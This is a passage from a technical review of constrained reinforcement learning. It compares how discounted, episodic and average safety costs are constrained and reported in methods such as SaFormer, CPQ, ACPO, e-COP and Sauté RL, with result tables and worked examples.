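| Medium | SaFormer | 398.9, met | 4,519 | 4,487, met | 4,661 |
| | BCQ-Lagrangian | 421.7, over | 4,735 | 4,530, over | 4,729 |
| | CPQ | 400.8, over | 4,728 | 4,548, over | 5,412 |
| | Decision Transformer | 441.9 | 4,987 | 4,532 | 4,987 |
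| Medium-replay | SaFormer | 397.4, met | 3,322 | 4,290, met | 3,019 |
| | BCQ-Lagrangian | 417.9, over | 3,604 | 4,444, over | 3,191 |
| | CPQ | 409.6, over | 3,731 | 4,408, over | 4,318 |
| | Decision Transformer | 436.2 | 4,270 | 4,449 | 4,270 |
| Medium-expert | SaFormer | 395.2, met | 9,125 | 4,297, met | 11,000 |
| | BCQ-Lagrangian | 425.1, over | 4,642 | 4,469, over | 4,903 |
| | CPQ | 393.9, met | 9,870 | 4,370, over | 9,221 |
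| | Decision Transformer | 429.8 | 5,054 | 4,479 | 5,054 |

SaFormer met all six limits and BCQ-Lagrangian met none. CPQ met one discounted limit and exceeded another by less than 1. The paper's text reports only one discounted violation for CPQ, but the printed costs exceed 400 on two datasets.

As a percentage of the limit, BCQ-Lagrangian's overshoot was actually smaller in the undiscounted setting, at 1% to 4% instead of 4% to 6%. That is misleading, because the undiscounted limits were closer to what an unconstrained robot does anyway. A better measure is how much of the gap between Decision Transformer's cost and the limit each algorithm closed:

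| Dataset | BCQ-Lagrangian, discounted | BCQ-Lagrangian, undiscounted | CPQ, discounted | CPQ, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 48% | 5% | 98% | −39% |
| Medium-replay | 51% | 3% | 73% | 27% |
| Medium-expert | 16% | 6% | 120% | 61% |

With a discount factor of 1, BCQ-Lagrangian behaved almost as if it had no constraint. CPQ kept some control over cost on two datasets, but on the medium dataset its cost was higher than Decision Transformer's.

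The medium dataset gives the clearest comparison because both limits there happen to be 41.89 below Decision Transformer's cost. To meet the episodic limit, the robot has to use 41.89 fewer units of torque than Decision Transformer, at any time in the episode. The discounted limit requires at least as large a reduction, and a larger one the later it comes. The episodic limit was therefore no harder to meet, yet CPQ missed it by 58 and almost met the discounted one.

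The paper's claim that the critics became unstable rests on the learning curves. The final results don't clearly show this instability, since their spread relative to the limit is about the same in both settings.

### Why a bootstrapped critic struggles at γ = 1

Suppose the robot uses 4.3 units of torque on every step and the critic starts by predicting zero everywhere. After one round of updates it predicts 4.3, the cost of a single step. After two rounds it predicts about 8.6, because the target now includes the earlier prediction for the next state. The predictions level off at 430 with a discount factor of 0.99, but with a factor of 1 they keep rising by 4.3 per round and take 1,000 rounds to reach the true episodic cost of 4,300.

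Without discounting, the critic's cost estimates can grow without limit unless the program sets the future cost to zero at the time limit. HalfCheetah episodes don't end when the robot falls, so they end only at the time limit. If the program ignores that limit, the critic has to satisfy $V = 4.3 + V$, which has no finite solution. The paper doesn't specify how BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ treated the last step.

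Without discounting, errors also no longer shrink. A running robot returns to nearly the same posture with every stride, say every 20 steps. If the estimate for one posture is 10 too high, that error shrinks to 8.2 after one stride at $\gamma = 0.99$, but stays at 10 after every stride at $\gamma = 1$.

Larger targets also make good actions harder to recognize. HalfCheetah has six motors with commands between −1 and 1, so one action changes the current step's cost by at most 6. A 1% error in the critic's prediction is about 4 when the prediction is 430, but 43 when it is 4,300.

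CPQ deliberately raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions, which adds another source of error. In Xu and colleagues' formula, these increases accumulate along the robot's future path and can grow by a factor of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The formula is undefined at $\gamma = 1$ because it requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse.

#### A critic without a clock

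The true remaining cost is 4,300 at the start and 430 with 100 steps to go, but the robot's posture and speed don't show which step it is on. Even a critic that stops correctly at step 1,000 will therefore tend towards an average, about 2,150, if those are its only inputs.

This could explain BCQ-Lagrangian's results even if training was stable. In Xu and colleagues' formulation of such methods, the limit applies to the critic's average prediction over the recorded states. An average of 2,150 is far below 4,300, so the multiplier would fall to zero and the constraint would have no effect. BCQ-Lagrangian's episodic costs in the table are all within 10 of Decision Transformer's, which fits this explanation.

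The average works much better with discounting. In the equation that links the average prediction to the episodic cost, the average has the factor $T(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 1$ this factor is zero, leaving

$$J_T = V_0 - V_T.$$

Only the predictions at the start and end of the episode still matter.

If the critics instead ignored the time limit, their predictions would eventually exceed 4,300 everywhere. BCQ-Lagrangian's multiplier would then keep rising, and CPQ would reject every action and have no basis for choosing between them. The critics' predictions during training would show which of these failures occurred, but *SaFormer* doesn't report them and attributes the failures to Q-learning in general.

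SaFormer avoids both problems. It doesn't feed predictions back into its targets, and its remaining allowance roughly indicates how many steps are left. At 4.3 per step, an allowance of 430 means that about 100 steps remain.

### What the comparison cannot separate

Besides the discount factor, the two settings differed in their cost limits and in where those limits fell relative to the recorded data. On the medium dataset, only 10% of recorded runs have an episodic cost below the limit of 4,490, while on medium-expert, more than half are below 4,300. The paper gives no such figures for discounted cost, so the data may not cover the two sets of limits equally well.

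A robot can meet the discounted limit of 400 by saving torque only at the beginning, although the limit looks stricter under the usual conversion, which turns 4,300 into 430 and 4,490 into 449. On the medium dataset, using 0.66 units less torque on each of the first 100 steps would lower Decision Transformer's discounted cost by 42, enough to meet the limit, but would lower its episodic cost by only 66, or 1.5%. Decision Transformer is the only method with a policy scored under both criteria, so the results don't show whether the policies that met the discounted limit also kept torque low over the whole run.

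Tuning may also have contributed. The paper lists one set of settings for each algorithm, although undiscounted costs are about ten times larger than discounted ones. For example, CPQ's penalty on unfamiliar actions has a fixed weight of 5, whereas Xu and colleagues adjust this weight during training until the predicted cost of such actions reaches 1.5 times the limit.

SaFormer also has more information than its rivals. It uses 20 steps of history and the remaining allowance, while the usual critics take only the current state and action as input. Testing a version of CPQ that also receives the step number would help separate the effect of bootstrapping from the effect of lacking that number. SaFormer's designers ran the comparison, and one of them, Haoran Xu, is also the first author of CPQ.

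Avoiding a bootstrapped critic does not guarantee safety either. In further undiscounted tests with four limits per dataset, SaFormer met 11 of 12 limits on HalfCheetah and 10 of 12 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but only 5 of 12 on Walker2d, a two-legged one. These tests did not include the rival methods.

The most useful missing test for a designer with an episodic budget is CPQ with a discount factor of 0.99 and the converted limit of 430, scored on episodic cost. It would show whether a stable critic with an approximate limit does better than an unstable one with the right limit.

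### How other offline work counts cost

#### COptiDICE: a limit on cost per step

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) learns a weight for each recorded state and action instead of using separate critics for reward and cost. If the new policy would reach a state as often as it appears in the records, but choose an action there three times as often, the weight is 3. The weighted average of the recorded costs then estimates the new policy's cost.

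When the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, this estimate is the discounted cost multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which puts it on a per-step scale. When $\gamma$ is 1, it is the long-run average cost. In both cases, a budget of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 becomes a limit of 0.025, so expressing the limit per step already includes the even-spread conversion.

The timing problem remains when $\gamma$ is below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the policy that is unsafe for the last 500 of its 1,000 steps has a cost of only 0.0065 on this scale, well within the limit. Lee and colleagues report average cost in their robot-control experiments, so the reported cost can differ from the discounted cost being constrained, even though both have the same unit.

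The COptiDICE paper also explains why estimation errors matter more for cost than for reward. To choose between actions, an algorithm mainly needs to rank their rewards correctly, but to enforce a limit it needs the actual size of the cost. COptiDICE therefore keeps an upper estimate of the cost within the limit. In the paper's tests, a simpler version without this margin frequently exceeded the limit.

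#### DSRL: episodic cost divided by the budget

The standard offline benchmark is DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduce in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It contains recorded runs for 38 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. Both its constraint and its results use undiscounted cost. The reported number is the normalized cost,

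$$C_{\text{normalized}} = \frac{C_\pi + \varepsilon}{\kappa + \varepsilon},$$

where $C_\pi$ is the policy's episodic cost, $\kappa$ is the budget and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A policy counts as safe if the result is below 1.

The original results average the normalized cost over three budgets: 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the others. An algorithm can therefore average below 1 without meeting every budget. For example, a robot with 30 unsafe steps under all three Safety-Gymnasium budgets has normalized costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, which counts as safe, although the robot exceeded the strictest budget by 50%.

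The average normalized costs over all 38 tasks were:

| Tasks | BCQ-Lagrangian | CPQ | COptiDICE | Constrained Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 3.29 | 2.79 | 2.65 | 1.06 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 3.11 | 1.12 | 2.55 | 1.04 |
| MetaDrive | 2.05 | 0.06 | 2.77 | 0.80 |

Constrained Decision Transformer is a sequence model that, like SaFormer, takes the target reward and the cost limit as inputs. It did best overall, though its average cost slightly exceeded the budget in two of the three groups. CPQ had a very low cost in MetaDrive, but its reward was below that of the worst recorded runs. Liu, Guo and colleagues blame inaccurate cost predictions. A critic that underestimates cost leads the policy to take too many risks, while one that overestimates it makes the policy too cautious.

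They also suspect that long episodes make training harder. The Circle tasks are almost identical in the two robot benchmarks, but the Safety-Gymnasium versions have more steps, and each step is shorter. CPQ's normalized cost with the Car robot was 0.33 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and at least 2.29 in Safety-Gymnasium. Long-range cost prediction can't be the whole reason, because the normalized cost of a method that only imitates safe recorded runs, without a critic, also rose from 0.84 to at least 1.38.

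#### Offline papers from 2025 and 2026

Most recent offline work uses DSRL's evaluation criterion, whatever signal it trains on. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) reports normalized cost per episode, and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same measure to compare a new sequence model with BCQ-Lagrangian, CPQ and COptiDICE. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches that SaFormer compared. Its transformer subtracts each undiscounted cost from an allowance, as SaFormer does, and the method also trains cost critics.

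*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses information about which individual states are safe in training, but average episodic cost in evaluation. According to the paper, its results therefore measure compliance with DSRL's criterion, not safety in every state. Its budgets are 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other tasks, much stricter than most of the original ones, so its normalized costs aren't directly comparable with those in the table above.

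Liu, Li and Zhang (2025) address the mismatch in *C2IQL*. They found that "inaccurate discounted approximations of constraints" limited their first algorithm, and added a model that reconstructs undiscounted costs from discounted values. Many different episodic costs can produce the same discounted value, so such a model needs further information, such as when costs usually occur in the data. In a summary for general readers, they call the gap between undiscounted constraints and discounted values "critical".

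None of these papers appears to report discounted cost alongside episodic cost. Adding it would require only a second sum over the costs of the same test episodes, with no new training.

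## Training on average or episodic cost directly

The critics tested in *SaFormer* with a discount factor of 1 may have had no finite cost to predict. A critic can still work without discounting if its target stays finite. If a robot runs indefinitely, the critic can predict how much the robot's future cost will exceed what it would accumulate at its average rate. For a known number of steps, the critic can predict the remaining cost, as long as it receives the number of steps left as an input. Deep learning algorithms exist for both cases and don't need a discounted threshold.

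### A critic that subtracts the average

Zhang and Ross built an average-reward version of TRPO, which they call ATRPO, and an appendix extends the idea to costs. The program first estimates the current policy's average cost per step, $J_{\text{avg}}$, from a batch of experience. Its cost critic then learns

$$\bar V_C(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\bigl(c_t - J_{\text{avg}}\bigr)\,\Big|\,s_0 = s\right],$$

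the extra cost that follows from being in state $s$. Suppose a robot is normally unsafe on one step in ten. It is now inside a hazard zone and needs five more unsafe steps to get out, after which it behaves as usual. Five ordinary steps would cost 0.5, so the extra cost is 4.5.

The critic's training target is $c_t - J_{\text{avg}} + \bar V_C(s_{t+1})$. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 in ordinary TRPO would leave out the $J_{\text{avg}}$ term. For the running robot that uses 4.3 units of torque on every step, the value equation would then be $V = 4.3 + V$, which has no solution. Subtracting the average cost gives $V = 4.3 - 4.3 + V$, which any constant solves. The choice of constant doesn't matter because cost advantages depend only on differences in value between states.

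With a perfect critic of this kind, delayed harm also counts in full. The route that leads to 100 unsafe steps 600 steps later has an extra cost of 100, compared with 0.15 at $\gamma = 0.99$. This requires the program to treat restarts as part of one long run, so that the agent faces the choice repeatedly. A real critic may still fail to connect the choice to the later harm. ATRPO uses generalized advantage estimation with a parameter of 0.95, so observed rewards count for only about 20 steps ahead and the critic has to estimate the rest.

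### From the discount factor to Kemeny's constant

CPO and TRPO predict the effect of an update from states that the old policy visited, and their theory bounds the resulting error. Expressed as cost per step, the error in CPO's bound is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where $\varepsilon_\gamma$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. $D$ is the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $\varepsilon_\gamma$ settles at a finite value but $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows without limit. Zhang and Ross prove that the guarantees of both algorithms therefore become empty for average reward.

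Discounting limits how much a shift in the robot's whereabouts can matter, as *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* points out. Without discounting, something else has to limit it. Zhang and Ross use Kemeny's constant, $\kappa$, which reflects how fast a system forgets its starting state. To define it, pick a target state at random, with each state's probability equal to the share of time the robot spends there in the long run. Kemeny's constant is the expected number of steps to reach that target, and it is the same from every starting state. In the new bound, the prediction error is at most

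$$2\,\varepsilon\,(\kappa - 1)\,D,$$

with $\kappa$ taken for the policy that forgets most slowly.

Suppose the robot moves between a safe room and a dangerous one, where every step costs 1. One action moves it to the other room 1% of the time, and a second action does so 99% of the time. The old policy always uses the first action, so the robot spends half its time in each room and its average cost is 0.5. Kemeny's constant is 51, because the target is equally likely to be the other room, which takes 100 steps to reach on average, or the current room, which takes 2 steps to return to on average.

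The new policy uses the quick exit on 1% of the steps in the dangerous room. The chance of leaving that room rises from 1% to 1.98%, and the average cost falls to 0.336. The prediction from the old policy's states is 0.255, so the error is 0.08. The bounds allow:

| Bound | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|
| CPO, γ = 0.99 | 0.32 |
| CPO, γ = 0.999 | 4.7 |
| CPO, γ = 0.9999 | 49 |
| Zhang and Ross, average cost | 0.245 |

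No average cost can exceed 1, so CPO's bound is useless here from 0.999 on, while the new one still rules something out.

That advantage disappears in larger problems, because reaching one particular state takes a long time when there are many states, even in a system that forgets its past very quickly. With $n$ states, $\kappa - 1$ is at least $(n-1)/2$, or about 500,000 for a million states. A second version of the bound replaces $\kappa - 1$ with a measure that need not grow with the number of states, but nobody can compute either quantity for a simulated robot. The Kemeny version also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other under every policy, which is false if the robot can break permanently.

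### An average-cost version of CPO

Tessler and colleagues, who developed RCPO, had argued that trust region methods such as CPO cannot handle constraints on average cost. Zhang and Ross answer this with a small change to the algorithm. The new policy has to satisfy

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi_k) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[\bar A_C(s,a)\bigr] \le b,$$

where $d_{\pi_k}$ is the share of time the current policy spends in each state, $\bar A_C$ is the cost advantage computed from the new critic and $b$ is the budget per step. CPO multiplies the average advantage by the effective horizon, but here it already has the right scale. The rest of the update stays the same.

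If the new policy meets this condition within a trust region of size $\delta$, its true average cost exceeds $b$ by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,(\kappa-1)\,\varepsilon$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 51$, that is about $7\varepsilon$, compared with $28\varepsilon$ per step for CPO at $\gamma = 0.995$. Tessler and colleagues were therefore wrong that the approach cannot work, but the guarantee is still weak. If each step costs 0 or 1, the average cost cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.14.

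The experiment in the appendix trained three simulated robots to keep their average speed below 2.0. They met this constraint while still earning good rewards. But the only comparison was with unconstrained ATRPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether average-cost training controls cost better than discounted training. The task was also easy, because speed adds to the cost on every step and a robot can reduce that cost immediately by slowing down.

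### A tenfold difference on longer runs

The reward experiments provide stronger evidence about the mismatch. Zhang and Ross trained HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid to run as fast as possible, with 10 million steps of experience and ten random seeds. They compared ATRPO with TRPO at several discount factors and scored both on undiscounted reward. During training, a robot that fell lost 100 units of reward and continued from a new starting position, which approximates an endless run.

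On HalfCheetah, TRPO with its best discount factor did as well as ATRPO. On Humanoid, ATRPO got 50.1% more reward than the best discounted TRPO in tests of up to 1,000 steps, and 913% more in tests of up to 10,000 steps.

Falls explain most of the larger gap. In ten long runs, the humanoid trained with discounting lasted 883 steps on average (median 452.5), while the one trained on average reward completed all 10,000 steps every time. The average-reward humanoid therefore lasted about eleven times as long and earned about ten times the reward. In its best run, the discounted humanoid was faster at first but less steady, and it fell after 4,806 steps.

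That robot's discount factor was 0.95, so a fall 100 steps ahead had a weight of only 0.006. A test of 1,000 steps would have shown its best run as a complete success. The same could happen with a safety cost, but this experiment measured reward and had no cost budget.

The penalty for falling probably did not cause the result. ATRPO also beat TRPO trained in the usual way, with episodes that end at a fall. Penalties of 200 or 500 made ATRPO worse on Humanoid, though it still did better than TRPO.

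### Why a higher discount factor did not close the gap

Raising the discount factor above 0.95 makes training less short-sighted, but higher values did not reliably help when Zhang and Ross tried them. The best factor was 0.99 for HalfCheetah and Ant but 0.95 for Humanoid, the robot that stood to benefit most from a longer horizon.

They list several possible reasons from earlier research: noisier gradients, a more complicated set of candidate policies, slower convergence and worse generalization from limited data. A classical formula that they restate suggests another. For $\gamma$ close to 1, a discounted cost critic has to learn approximately

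$$V_C(s) \approx \frac{J_{\text{avg}}}{1-\gamma} + \bar V_C(s).$$

Only the second term varies between states, so it alone shows which states are dangerous. For the robot with an average cost of 0.1, the first term is 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$, 100 at 0.999 and 1,000 at 0.9999, while the extra cost of being inside the hazard zone stays near 4.5. If the critic's predictions are off by about 1%, by different amounts in different states, the errors grow from 0.1 to 1 to 10, and the last is large enough to obscure the 4.5 difference. An average-cost critic avoids this problem because it does not have to learn the large constant.

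### ACPO against discounted baselines

Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, argue that discounting costs leads algorithms towards policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. The late policy from the worked example is one such policy. It easily passes the discounted threshold, but its average cost is 0.5 when restarts are counted as part of one run, twenty times a budget of 0.025.

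Their algorithm, Average-Constrained Policy Optimization (ACPO), solves nearly the same update problem as the one in Zhang and Ross's 2021 appendix. They describe it as the first practical algorithm of its kind and say that earlier average-reward methods cannot include constraints, but the appendix had already included them. It also used the abbreviation ACPO, for "Average Cost CPO".

One difference between ACPO and CPO is how they update a policy that is over budget. CPO moves in the direction that lowers cost fastest. ACPO mixes this direction with the one that lowers reward fastest, weighted 0.75 to 0.25, because in these tasks less reward usually means less cost. The evidence for the mixture is weak, since the paper reports that CPO's original step was one of the two best settings.

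Agnihotri and colleagues also offer a tighter error bound. It replaces $\kappa - 1$ with $1/\sqrt{1-\lambda_2}$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix and is close to 1 when the effect of the starting state fades slowly. The two-room example contradicts this bound. Its slowest policy has $\lambda_2 = 0.98$, so the factor is 7.1 instead of 50, and the bound allows an error of at most 0.035. The new policy's average cost should then be at most 0.29, but it is 0.336. The algorithm never computes this factor, so the mistake affects the guarantee but not the experiments.

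The experiments used CPO's Circle and Gather tasks and two traffic simulations, one where the agent controls the lights in a small road network and one where it steers some of the vehicles through a bottleneck. In the Gather task, ACPO earned 52.5% more reward than CPO with the point robot and 41.1% more with the ant. It earned 36.1% and 61.5% more, respectively, than PCPO, a close variant of CPO. According to the paper, the higher reward did not come with more violations. In the traffic tasks, ACPO went over the limit more often but still did better than the other methods.

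The baselines' settings may partly explain these leads. CPO, PCPO and PPO all used a discount factor of 0.999, whereas the original CPO experiments used 0.995. The higher value brings their criterion closer to average cost, but Zhang and Ross's results suggest that it also makes learning harder. A fairer test would have included discounted methods at 0.99 or 0.995 with a converted budget.

The paper doesn't describe any conversion between average and discounted cost limits. At $\gamma = 0.999$, an average cost of 0.025 per step corresponds to a discounted cost of 25. If CPO had received 0.025 as its discounted limit, it would have had to avoid nearly every violation, and would have lost reward for that reason alone. The graphs make this unlikely, because the average cost axis for the ant's Circle task reaches 21. An unsafe step there costs 1, so the plotted values must be totals over a run.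 Some of the baseline code also came from OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents, whose CPO probably compares an undiscounted total with the limit. If so, the baselines needed no conversion, but only the code could confirm this.

The comparison with Lagrangian methods is even weaker. Agnihotri and colleagues gave ATRPO and PPO a fixed weight on cost, between 0.45 and 0.60, chosen by hand for each task. The two methods' poor results are therefore little evidence of how PPO-Lagrangian, or an average-cost method with an automatically adjusted multiplier, would perform.

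### A bad start

Average cost also has a flaw, because early violations don't affect it in a run that never restarts. The next table shows four patterns of behaviour, with equivalent budgets of 25, 2.5 and 0.025.

| Unsafe steps | First 1,000 steps, undiscounted | Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Average over an endless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step in 40, at random | 25 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| Every step from 500 on | 500 | 0.66 | 1 |
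| First 25 steps only | 25 | 22.2 | 0 |
| First 500 steps only | 500 | 99.3 | 0 |

Discounted cost does not capture the second pattern, and average cost does not capture the last one. Average cost alone is therefore not enough when the start-up phase is dangerous, such as when a machine is warming up or a vehicle is leaving a crowded depot.

Regular restarts make the average cost count violations early in an episode. If every episode lasts exactly $T$ steps and the program treats all episodes as one continuous run, the average cost is the episodic cost divided by $T$. A policy with 500 unsafe steps at the start of each 1,000-step episode then has an average cost of 0.5. So for Safety Gym's fixed-length episodes, a budget of 0.025 per step is equivalent to 25 per episode, regardless of when the violations occur. The two budgets differ again if a fall can end an episode early.

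Average cost therefore suits tasks without a natural end, such as controlling traffic lights or running a warehouse robot all day. It doesn't require a clock or a planned stopping time, but it can't express a limit on a single mission.

### e-COP: a policy for every step

For tasks of fixed length, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *e-COP*, constrain the plain sum of costs over an episode of $H$ steps. Their starting point is an exact formula for the change in cost when a policy $\pi'$ gives way to a policy $\pi$:

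$$J_H(\pi) - J_H(\pi') = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h,a_h\sim\pi}\bigl[A_{C,h}^{\pi'}(s_h,a_h)\bigr].$$

The cost advantage $A_{C,h}^{\pi'}$ now depends on the step $h$. It measures how much an action at step $h$ changes the undiscounted cost from that step to the end of the episode, if the robot follows the old policy afterwards.

The proof replaces the old policy one step at a time. If the robot takes its first action from the new policy and the rest from the old one, the expected cost changes by the advantage of that first action. Taking the second action from the new policy too adds that action's advantage, and so on to step $H$. The formula contains no discount factor and makes no assumption about how quickly the influence of earlier states fades. If the new policy's actions have an average cost advantage of 0.01 on each of 1,000 steps, the episodic cost rises by 10.

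The best policy for a fixed-length episode usually depends on the time left. With 500 steps to go, driving through a hazard zone may be worthwhile because the robot can still reach several goals, but with five steps to go, the robot would incur the cost without reaching any. e-COP therefore has separate policy parameters for every step. After each round of experience, it updates them backwards from the last step, starting each step's parameters from those it has just computed for the following step.

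The undiscounted cost critic also needs the step number as an input, which the critics in *SaFormer* probably lacked. Agnihotri and colleagues define the predicted costs separately for each step, but their pseudocode lists only one critic network per signal and doesn't show the step number as an input. Anyone implementing the method would need to add it.

The update resembles PPO with a penalty. Its Lagrange multiplier is updated by the usual rule, using the measured episodic cost and a step size of $\beta$. An additional squared penalty takes effect slightly before the robot reaches its budget. With $\lambda = 10$ and $\beta = 5$, it begins when the predicted cost is 2 below the limit. The early start is meant to prevent the abrupt changes in behaviour that occur when a penalty appears only at the limit. The printed loss function gives the clipped cost term a minus sign, which is presumably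 a misprint, because minimizing the loss would then raise cost.

### What the e-COP results show

The experiments covered eight tasks, several of them from Safety Gym, with 200 steps per episode and five training runs each. The baselines were seven discounted methods, each using the discount factor that worked best for it. They included FOCOPS, which is a simpler relative of CPO, and P3O, which adds a penalty to PPO. The table shows the seven tasks that have a single budget.

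| Task | Budget | e-COP: reward | e-COP: cost | Best baseline within budget | Its reward | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circle | 10 | 110.5 | 9.8 | P3O | 89.1 | 9.9 |
| Ant, circle | 10 | 198.6 | 9.8 | P3O | 182.6 | 9.8 |
| Point, reach | 25 | 81.5 | 24.5 | PCPO | 73.2 | 24.9 |
| Ant, reach | 25 | 70.8 | 24.2 | P3O | 73.6 | 24.8 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 1,652.5 | 17.3 | FOCOPS | 1,734.1 | 19.7 |
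| Traffic lights | 75 | 258.1 | 71.3 | PPO-Lagrangian | 276.3 | 71.8 |
| Bottleneck | 50 | 345.1 | 49.7 | PPO-Lagrangian | 298.3 | 41.4 |

e-COP met every budget on average. It earned the most reward among the methods within budget in four of these seven tasks, and also in a navigation task with two budgets.

The baselines' costs suggest that they, too, used limits on the right scale, although the main text mentions no conversion of the limits. In the point robot's circle task, all seven baselines had episodic costs between 9.3 and 10.2. If a method had held its discounted cost at 10 with $\gamma = 0.99$, its episodic cost would have been about 23 for evenly spread violations. Either the baselines' code compared undiscounted totals with the budget, or someone converted the limits.

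Most of the baselines met the episodic budget or came close, and e-COP's advantage over them was mainly in reward. The experiments therefore don't show that discounted methods fail to meet an episodic budget. CPO exceeded the budget by a third or more in the two reach tasks, but it stayed under in the point robot's circle task, so a wrongly scaled limit probably doesn't explain the overruns.

Even that advantage may have little to do with discounting. In a further test on two tasks with a budget of 20, Agnihotri and colleagues compared a fixed $\beta$ with one that the program increases during training:

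| Task | e-COP, fixed β | e-COP, adaptive β | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, circle: reward | 145.2–150.5 | 165.3–168.6 | 162.4 |
| Ant, reach: reward | 48.2–53.2 | 58.6–65.2 | 61.1 |

With a fixed $\beta$, e-COP did worse than P3O in both tasks, despite its undiscounted objective and separate policies for each step. With the adjustable penalty, e-COP no longer did worse. The paper doesn't include a version of e-COP with discounting added, which would be a direct test of the undiscounted objective's effect.

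Episodes of 200 steps also make the problem easier than Safety Gym's usual 1,000. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the last of 200 steps still has a weight of 0.14, and an undiscounted sum over 200 steps varies much less by chance than one over 1,000. e-COP is awkward to scale to longer episodes because it needs a separate set of parameters for each step, although a single network with the step number as an input would avoid this. It also requires the episode length in advance, so a robot trained for 200 steps has no policy for step 201.

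### Keeping the discount and correcting it

Another option is to keep a discounted critic and change the signal it learns from. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) studies this for rewards. It bounds how much total reward an agent can lose by training on discounted reward. One term of the bound depends on $1-\gamma$ and the length of the longest run, so better training cannot reduce it. This doesn't prove that the loss is large, because the term can exceed the largest possible loss. For 1,000 steps, $\gamma = 0.99$ and predicted values of up to 100, the term is at least 2,000, but no policy could lose more than 1,000 if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.

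They also claim that raising $\gamma$ can fail no matter how close it gets to 1. In their example, an agent moves from state A to state B for a reward of $-1$. From B it can finish for another reward of $-1$, or return to A for a reward of $\gamma$. Without discounting, each loop loses $1-\gamma$, so looping forever loses an unlimited amount. But the discounted total is always higher for looping than for finishing.

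The example works only because the reward changes with the discount factor. Suppose the reward for returning to A is fixed at 0.99. With $\gamma = 0.99$, looping from state A has a discounted value of −1 and finishing has −1.99, so the agent loops. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the values are −5.5 and −2.0, so the agent finishes. In a fixed environment like this one, a high enough discount factor solves the problem in principle. Zhang and Ross found that agents learn badly at such factors, which is the more important obstacle in practice.

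Yin and colleagues propose two corrections. One changes the value the critic assigns to the end of an episode. In the loop example, a bonus of $2/\gamma$ for finishing makes the discounted and total rewards favour the same policy. This can't help in Safety Gym, where every episode has the same length, because each episode's discounted total would shift by the same amount. A policy with late violations would rank as high as before.

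The other correction changes the recorded rewards. It ranks past runs by total reward and reassigns their discounted totals in the same order, so the run with the highest total reward gets the highest discounted total. For high-scoring runs, it also enforces a minimum difference between neighbouring discounted totals. It then spreads the necessary changes over the rewards within each run and trains an off-policy algorithm on the result. According to the paper, this makes such algorithms less sensitive to the discount factor and improves their performance in long tasks.

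The same procedure would put the three policies from the worked example in the right order, raising the late policy's discounted cost from 0.65 to 22.2, the highest of the three. However, a budget depends on the size of the cost as well as the order. The designer would have to look up which adjusted value corresponds to an episodic cost of 25, and that value would depend on which runs were recorded. Spreading the adjustment over a whole run also makes it harder to learn which step was dangerous.

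With a clock, the program can correct for discounting exactly by dividing each cost by $\gamma^t$, which makes the discounted sum equal the episodic cost. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 900 then enters the critic's training data as a cost of about 8,500, while one at step 0 enters as 1. The critic has to make accurate predictions across that entire range.

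## Carrying the remaining budget in the state

A robot with a budget of 25 unsafe steps should act differently after 24 of them than after none. Most of the policies described so far can't do this, because the state includes the robot's position and speed but not how many unsafe steps it has already taken. Several methods therefore add the cost so far, or the budget left, to the state, as SaFormer does with its remaining allowance. The program can then penalize an overrun at the step where it happens. Counting past costs doesn't require a critic, so they don't need to be discounted.

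### A counter that starts at the budget

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add one number to the state, the remaining budget $z$. It starts at $d$, and after each step the program updates it:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma_{\text{cost}}}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

The update divides by $\gamma_{\text{cost}}$ because the general form of the method limits discounted cost. A cost of 1 at step $t$ reduces the original budget by only $\gamma_{\text{cost}}^t$, so the same remaining budget allows more unsafe steps later in the episode. Dividing at every step expresses the remaining budget in units of cost at the current step, so the update does not depend on $t$.

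The method also replaces the robot's usual reward with $-n$, where $n$ is a large number, on every step where $z$ is negative. Costs are never negative, so once $z$ falls below zero, it stays there until the episode ends. If $n$ is infinite and some policy can stay within the budget in every episode, apart from events of probability zero, then an optimal policy does so too.

These changes affect only the environment, so any standard algorithm can train on it. One policy can also work for many budgets, because the budget is the starting value of $z$. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy on random budgets between 5 and 100 and then chose the budget at test time.

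### A budget of 25 with and without discounting

The late policy from the worked example is safe for 500 steps and unsafe on the next 500. With a budget of 25, its remaining budget develops as follows:

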